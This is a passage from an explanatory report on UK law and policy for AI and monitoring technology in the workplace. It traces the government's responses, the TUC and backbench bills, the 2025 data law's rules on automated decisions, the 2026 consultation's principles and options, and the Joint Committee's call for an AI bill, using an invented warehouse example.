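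The government acknowledged that AI could increase workplace surveillance and discrimination in recruitment, and said that growth from AI "must not be at the expense of employment rights and protections for workers". However, it considered that Britain already had a "robust system" of employment law and enforcement. Its only new measure on the treatment of workers in that passage was updated guidance on AI in recruitment and human resources. It cited IFOW's research showing that firms adopting AI and robotics had, on balance, created jobs, but did not cite IFOW's legal proposals.

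The government still expected to introduce the "due regard" duty, but it would now first review how the voluntary approach was working and then decide whether the duty was necessary. The Conservatives lost power in July 2024 without having introduced it.

Regulators received £10 million between them to develop skills and tools for dealing with AI. On the same day the government announced £80 million for new AI research hubs. It asked 14 regulators, including the ICO, the EHRC and the Health and Safety Executive, to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. The inspectorate for employment agencies was not on the list, although it had featured in the white paper's example about recruitment.

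Ministers were more willing to consider legislation for the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. The UK Government set out a case for binding requirements on these companies and accepted that every country would eventually need laws on AI. One reason it gave for the requirements was that a single model has so many uses that it does not fit neatly under any one regulator. The APPG had made a similar argument about work, which also cuts across sectors, but ministers did not draw the same conclusion there. Rules for model developers would probably not have affected the warehouse, because its scheduling software need not use such a model and the company would still be responsible for the targets it chose.

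The funding and published plans in the response modestly addressed some critics' complaint that regulators were unprepared, and the government promised to look for gaps in regulators' powers. It relied on regulators to explain the existing routes to redress and continued to study who should be liable when AI causes harm. It proposed no new rights for workers or new duties for employers. Paul Nowak, the TUC's general secretary, said in a statement (TUC, 2024) that ministers were "still ducking this issue" and repeated the call for a law specifically about employment.

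The government's confidence in existing employment law remains open to doubt. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, found that the rules that apply at work still left the harms of algorithmic management, in which software does part of a manager's job, "largely unaddressed".

### Bills from outside the government

Three bills took up similar ideas while the government was deciding what to do. In May 2023 the Labour MP Mick Whitley introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights) Bill, which would have regulated AI at work and given workers and unions rights over its use. He used the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a bill but rarely leads to a law. The bill fell when the parliamentary session ended that October.

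Chris Holmes, the Conservative peer who had spoken in the 2022 debate on AI, introduced a broader bill in November 2023. It would have written the white paper's five principles into law, created an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and required businesses that use AI to appoint a responsible officer. It did not contain the APPG's specific rights for workers. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but the general election stopped it before the Commons could consider it. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025.

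The TUC's draft was the closest of the three to the Accountability for Algorithms Act. In September 2023 the TUC set up a taskforce to oversee the draft, and the employment barristers Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters wrote it. According to Personnel Today's *AI taskforce launched to address gaps in law*, the members included Whitley and David Davis, who had co-chaired the APPG when it recommended the Act. The industry body techUK and the CIPD also took part, so the taskforce represented a wider range of interests than the witnesses at the APPG's hearings.

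The TUC published the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill in April 2024. It would have required employers to assess the risks of AI before using it for important decisions about workers, and to consult the workers and their unions. It would also have let people ask for an explanation of a decision and for a human to reconsider it. Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like* explains that the draft did not have government backing and that the TUC intended it to generate debate. Nobody had introduced it in Parliament by the July election.

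## The Labour government and the 2026 consultation on workplace monitoring

Labour came to power in July 2024 with a promise that matched one part of the proposed Act. In its Plan to Make Work Pay, a programme of employment reforms, it promised to make the introduction of surveillance technology "subject to consultation and negotiation, with a view to agreement" with trade unions, or with elected staff representatives where there was no union. The full wording appears in the TUC's *Make Work Pay*, its September 2026 reply to the government's consultation. Labour called this commitment a minimum and said it would not override collective agreements on surveillance. The commitment did not include an impact assessment.

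### The Employment Rights Act and the missing AI bill

The Employment Rights Act 2025 carried out much of the plan, but *Workplace surveillance technologies*, a guide to the reforms by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists this measure as "Not part of the ERA". The government did not explain the omission in its later consultation paper, but it did write that a legal duty would be hard to define and could burden small firms. Ministers may therefore not have had a workable clause ready.

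In September 2025, Lord Leong, answering for the government, repeated that it had committed to consultation and negotiation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025). He did not say when the government would act or whether it would legislate.

In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the government said it would seek to legislate for the companies developing the most powerful AI models, but Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that no separate AI bill had followed more than two years later. Such a bill, like the rules the Conservatives had considered for these companies, would probably have done little for warehouse staff.

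### Automated decisions after the 2025 data law

Parliament did change the rules on decisions that a computer makes alone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles:

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. As before, the rules apply only to decisions with significant effects.
- Article 22B keeps tight limits on these decisions when they rely on sensitive data, such as information about health.
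- Article 22C requires safeguards. People must receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.
- Article 22D lets ministers refine the rules through regulations, for example on what counts as meaningful involvement.

Under the old article, an employer needed the person's explicit consent, a contract that made the automated decision necessary, or specific permission in law. Now it can usually rely on its own legitimate interests if it does not use sensitive data and puts the safeguards in place.

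The invented warehouse company could therefore let its software issue warnings without a manager, and the picker could ask for a person to look at her case. If the software used medical information to adjust the targets of disabled staff, the stricter limits would apply. Warnings that a manager approved without reading would still count as solely automated decisions, because token oversight is not meaningful involvement. But if the manager considered each case properly, the decision would no longer be solely automated, and the picker would lose the Article 22C safeguards but keep her other data protection rights.

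Employers used to have to qualify for an exception before they automated a significant decision, but now it is more often up to the worker to object afterwards. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told Computer Weekly that the Act had helped to "decimate" people's protections against automated decisions. She is right that protections have weakened, but "decimate" is too strong given the safeguards that remain.

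### What the government consulted on

The Department for Business and Trade opened its consultation on 8 July 2026 and closed it on 30 September. The proposals cover England, Wales and Scotland. In the foreword, ministers Kate Dearden and Kanishka Narayan linked workplace monitoring to the government's ambition for Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. They asked how to give workers a voice and whether regulation was necessary at all.

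The term "workplace monitoring technologies" in the UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026) covers digital tools that employers use to collect, track or analyse information about workers, or to make decisions from it. Ministers preferred it to "surveillance" because many of these tools now do more than observe people. Like the APPG's "algorithmic system", the term includes simple software as well as AI, so it could cover a rota formula that the 2023 white paper left out. But it is narrower than the APPG's term in that it refers to workers, and the tools listed in the consultation questions include GPS trackers, keystroke loggers and driver-facing cameras but nothing for recruitment. The facial analysis of job candidates that prompted IFOW's original work would probably fall outside it.

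The government admitted that it did not know how common monitoring was. Estimates since the pandemic ranged from 20% to 85%, which it put down to differences in definitions, sectors and people's awareness. It also cited a 2025 survey of managers, in which one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, and described this as a rise from one in five employers in the ICO's 2023 research. The difference may not reflect a real rise, because elsewhere in the paper the government describes the ICO's respondents as people who "suspected" monitoring at their workplace, which suggests that the ICO asked workers and not employers.

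Even a reliable figure would not show how often monitoring harms anyone, and the government wrote that "no intervention remains a legitimate outcome" if the evidence does not demonstrate a clear problem.

Its evidence on the benefits of consulting workers is also weak in places. It quoted research by the polling company Gallup, which found that business units in the top half for employee engagement were more than twice as likely to succeed as those in the bottom half. Gallup's "engagement" describes how involved and enthusiastic people feel about their work, not whether their employer consulted them about software.

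### The eight principles

The government proposed eight principles of good practice, which it intended to apply whichever option it chose:

1. **Purpose and rationale.** The employer explains which problem the technology should solve.
2. **Transparency and understanding.** Workers get clear information about the data and how it affects decisions.
3. **Worker engagement and voice.** The employer involves workers or their representatives, for instance by trying out a system with a small group and adjusting it.
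4. **Fairness and equality.** The employer checks whether the system disadvantages groups such as part-time or disabled staff.
5. **Necessity, proportionality and privacy.** The employer considers less intrusive methods, such as anonymised data.
6. **Human oversight and accountability.** Managers understand the system, and workers can challenge its results.
7. **Dignity and wellbeing.** The employer watches for effects on stress, workload and health.
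8. **Accuracy, reliability and review.** The employer keeps checking that the system works and is still needed.

An employer who followed all eight principles would do much of what the APPG wanted. They also suit the workplace better than the five in the white paper, which the government wrote for every use of AI. But they do not include an overall written assessment that the employer must disclose. Existing law requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk monitoring, but that assessment focuses on risks from using personal data and need not cover the quality of work as a whole.

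### The three options

The government put forward guidance, a statutory code and a new legal duty. It stated no preference and said that it might combine them.

**Non-statutory guidance** would explain existing law and good practice, with case studies and toolkits. The government could produce it quickly, revise it as technology changed, and use it to gather evidence before deciding whether to legislate. But workers would gain no new remedy, and the government accepted that the employers least interested in good practice might ignore the guidance.

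**A statutory code of practice** would have more legal weight. The business secretary would issue it under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, with Parliament's approval, and more detailed guidance would accompany it. Employment tribunals would take the code into account in existing types of claim, such as unfair dismissal or discrimination, but breaking it would not in itself be an offence or give a worker grounds for a claim. If the worker won and the employer had unreasonably failed to follow the code, the tribunal could increase compensation by up to 25%.

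This would help employees more than people with the weaker legal status of "worker", who can bring fewer kinds of tribunal claim. Workers include some people who find work through apps.

**A legal duty to consult and negotiate** would come closest to Labour's promise. Before introducing monitoring technology, employers would have to hold talks in good time with a union or elected representatives and try to reach agreement, but they could still go ahead if the talks failed. The duty would be modelled on the law on collective redundancies. If an employer did not consult properly, a tribunal could order it to pay the affected employees a protective award.

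The government raised several objections to this option. A broad definition of monitoring could catch harmless tools, while a narrow one might encourage employers to stay just outside it. Unlike a redundancy, which happens once, software changes through trials and updates, so it may be unclear when an employer has to consult again. Small firms may have no human resources staff to run the process. The duty would also need an Act of Parliament, so it would take longer to introduce than the alternatives.

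The government's own questions include possible answers to most of these difficulties. Parliament could limit the duty to high-risk tools and significant changes, or have it apply only when enough workers ask for talks. A lighter version would only require employers to provide information, listen to comments and record how they had considered them.

The questions also allow for a stronger law than the main proposal. Respondents could say that an employer should not proceed without agreement in certain high-risk cases, or that it should have to suspend a system until it had consulted properly.

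### The warehouse under each option

With guidance alone, the warehouse company could read the advice, speak to the union and adjust its targets, or it could buy the software and disclose only what data protection law requires. The picker warned for slow work would have no more rights than before.

Under the code, she still could not bring a claim just because the company had failed to explain her target. But if the company dismissed her and she won a claim for unfair dismissal, the tribunal could increase her award by up to 25% if the company had unreasonably ignored the code. On an award of £12,000, that would be up to £3,000. A colleague over 55 who won an age discrimination claim might also receive an increase. A worker with a back injury would normally sue in the civil courts, where the adjustment is not available.

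The duty to consult would apply earlier, before the company introduced the software. The company would have to explain the software to the union and discuss the targets and the two days' notice of shifts. The union could propose basing targets on the median worker, and the company could refuse, provided it had genuinely negotiated. If it had held no talks, staff might receive a protective award, but the software would stay in use unless Parliament also gave tribunals the power to suspend it. Agency staff might not be covered, because the government had not decided whether the duty should extend beyond employees.

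### How much of the proposed Act the options would supply

| What the proposed Act would have provided | Guidance | Statutory code | Duty to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of effects on work before use | Could recommend it | Could expect it | Not required |
| Separate equality assessment | Could recommend it | Could expect it | Not required |
| Disclosure of the assessment | Could recommend it | Could expect it | Only information needed for the talks |
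| Action on the findings | Could recommend it | Could expect it | Employer must consider objections |
| Full explanation for each worker | Could recommend it | Could expect it | Depends on the design of the law |
| Involvement of workers | Could recommend it | Could expect it | Required |
| Unions' own right to consultation | No | No | Yes |
| Regulator's power to suspend a system | No | No | No, though tribunals might get one |
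| Duties on software designers | No | No | No |

The duty to consult would go further than the Act on negotiation, because Labour promised talks aimed at agreement, while the APPG asked only for workers' "involvement". The duty could also give unions a say over ordinary monitoring software, not just "high-risk" AI.

The weakness of a duty to consult is that representatives would have to find the problems themselves. The warehouse company might never run the trial that revealed the higher failure rate among workers over 55, and the union might not know to ask for one. A well-organised union with technical advice could make good use of the talks, but newly elected representatives in a firm without a union would find it harder. The code and the duty would work better together, because the code could set out what an employer should check before the talks begin.

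### Replies to the consultation

The TUC welcomed the consultation and argued that employers were introducing these tools without the negotiation needed to make them fair and effective. It cited a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, in which more than 70% had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions on technology. The survey is large but old, and Prospect's members are mostly professionals and specialists, so it gives little idea of conditions in warehouses. The TUC had already shown its preference for legislation in its 2024 draft bill.

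The Communication Workers Union gave examples from postal work, telecoms, technology and financial services. A summary in CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026) links monitoring to stress, sickness absence and staff leaving, all of which cost employers money. The government had also written that excessive monitoring is associated with lower motivation and higher staff turnover. If that is right, many employers have a commercial reason to consult, but they may not do so, because a manager may see the gain in output from a new system at once and notice the resignations only later.

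On the business side, Gillham, Pati and Alam (2026), of the law firm Morrison Foerster, asked in *Monitoring Technologies in UK Workplaces* whether the proposals would make the law clearer or just more complicated. They pointed out that companies also monitor staff for security and to prevent fraud. Their question applies most obviously to the code, which the government conceded would add another set of expectations to those employers already face.

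### The Joint Committee's case for an AI bill

While the consultation was open, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for a much broader law. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), came out on 14 September after an inquiry with ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. Unlike the APPG, the committee is entitled to a reply from the government.

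The committee heard that employers' AI systems had flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It thought such harms were hard to put right because people often do not know that AI has affected them and cannot find out why it produced a particular result. It found that the existing law was "patchy and confused" and that there were many regulators but none in charge of coordinating them. The APPG had reached much the same view in 2021.

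The committee recommended an AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems, and a single independent regulator. The most dangerous uses would be illegal, and other high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. According to Rijo, the committee wanted to ban the use of AI to infer emotions, which could rule out some facial analysis of job candidates. Organisations would also have to give a "full and comprehensible explanation" of the purpose of any system with significant effects.

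The committee was especially critical of AI developers. The law applies mainly when someone uses a system, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary of the report. Large developers can also use contracts to pass liability on to their customers, who often have less power and know less about the risks. The committee wanted everyone in the supply chain to make checks suited to their role. In the warehouse example, the supplier chose to base targets on the fastest quarter of workers. The proposed Act would have made the supplier assess that choice, but none of the government's three options would.

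Some lawyers see less need for reform. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law applies to new technology, concluded that the law could generally deal with harms caused by AI (Freshfields, 2026). According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, the taskforce expected contracts to remain the main way of dividing risk between companies, and negligence claims to be the main route where no contract applied.

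The two positions are compatible. A court may be able to interpret a contract that leaves all the risk with the warehouse company, while the committee complains that the supplier could insist on such a contract. Claims for compensation also do not help a picker whose target is exhausting but has not yet injured her.

The committee's bill would also leave gaps in the workplace. It would cover only AI, so it might not apply to simple scheduling software. Its strictest rules would depend on the risk to human rights, and giving workers short notice of shifts might not pose enough risk for those rules to apply.

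### The position in December 2026

The government changed while the consultation was under way. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, merged the business and science departments, and moved digital policy to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over the consultation. Jonathan Reynolds returned to run the department, Jones (2026) reported in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*. He had been business secretary when the government introduced the Employment Rights Bill in 2024.

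Narayan, who had signed the consultation's foreword, became minister for AI on 20 July. He has posts in both the new department and the Cabinet Office, and the right to attend Cabinet. He had given evidence to the Joint Committee in February, and the committee was encouraged that he had stayed in the job. Employment rights and AI policy now belong to the same department, which removes one practical obstacle to a joint policy on AI at work.

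The government's reply to the committee was due on 14 November. Ten campaigners and researchers complained in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, that the reply had not arrived, and asked Burnham for an AI bill. Their examples came mainly from welfare, housing, asylum and facial recognition, and no trade union signed the letter.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees the new department, added to the pressure on 18 November with *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It lists gaps in the law on the most advanced AI, including weak powers to inspect models and unclear routes to redress, but it is mostly about the safety of those models and has less bearing on monitoring at work.

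The government has promised to publish a response to the workplace consultation but has not set a date. On 3 December, Hodge (2026) wrote in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* that the question was still under consideration.
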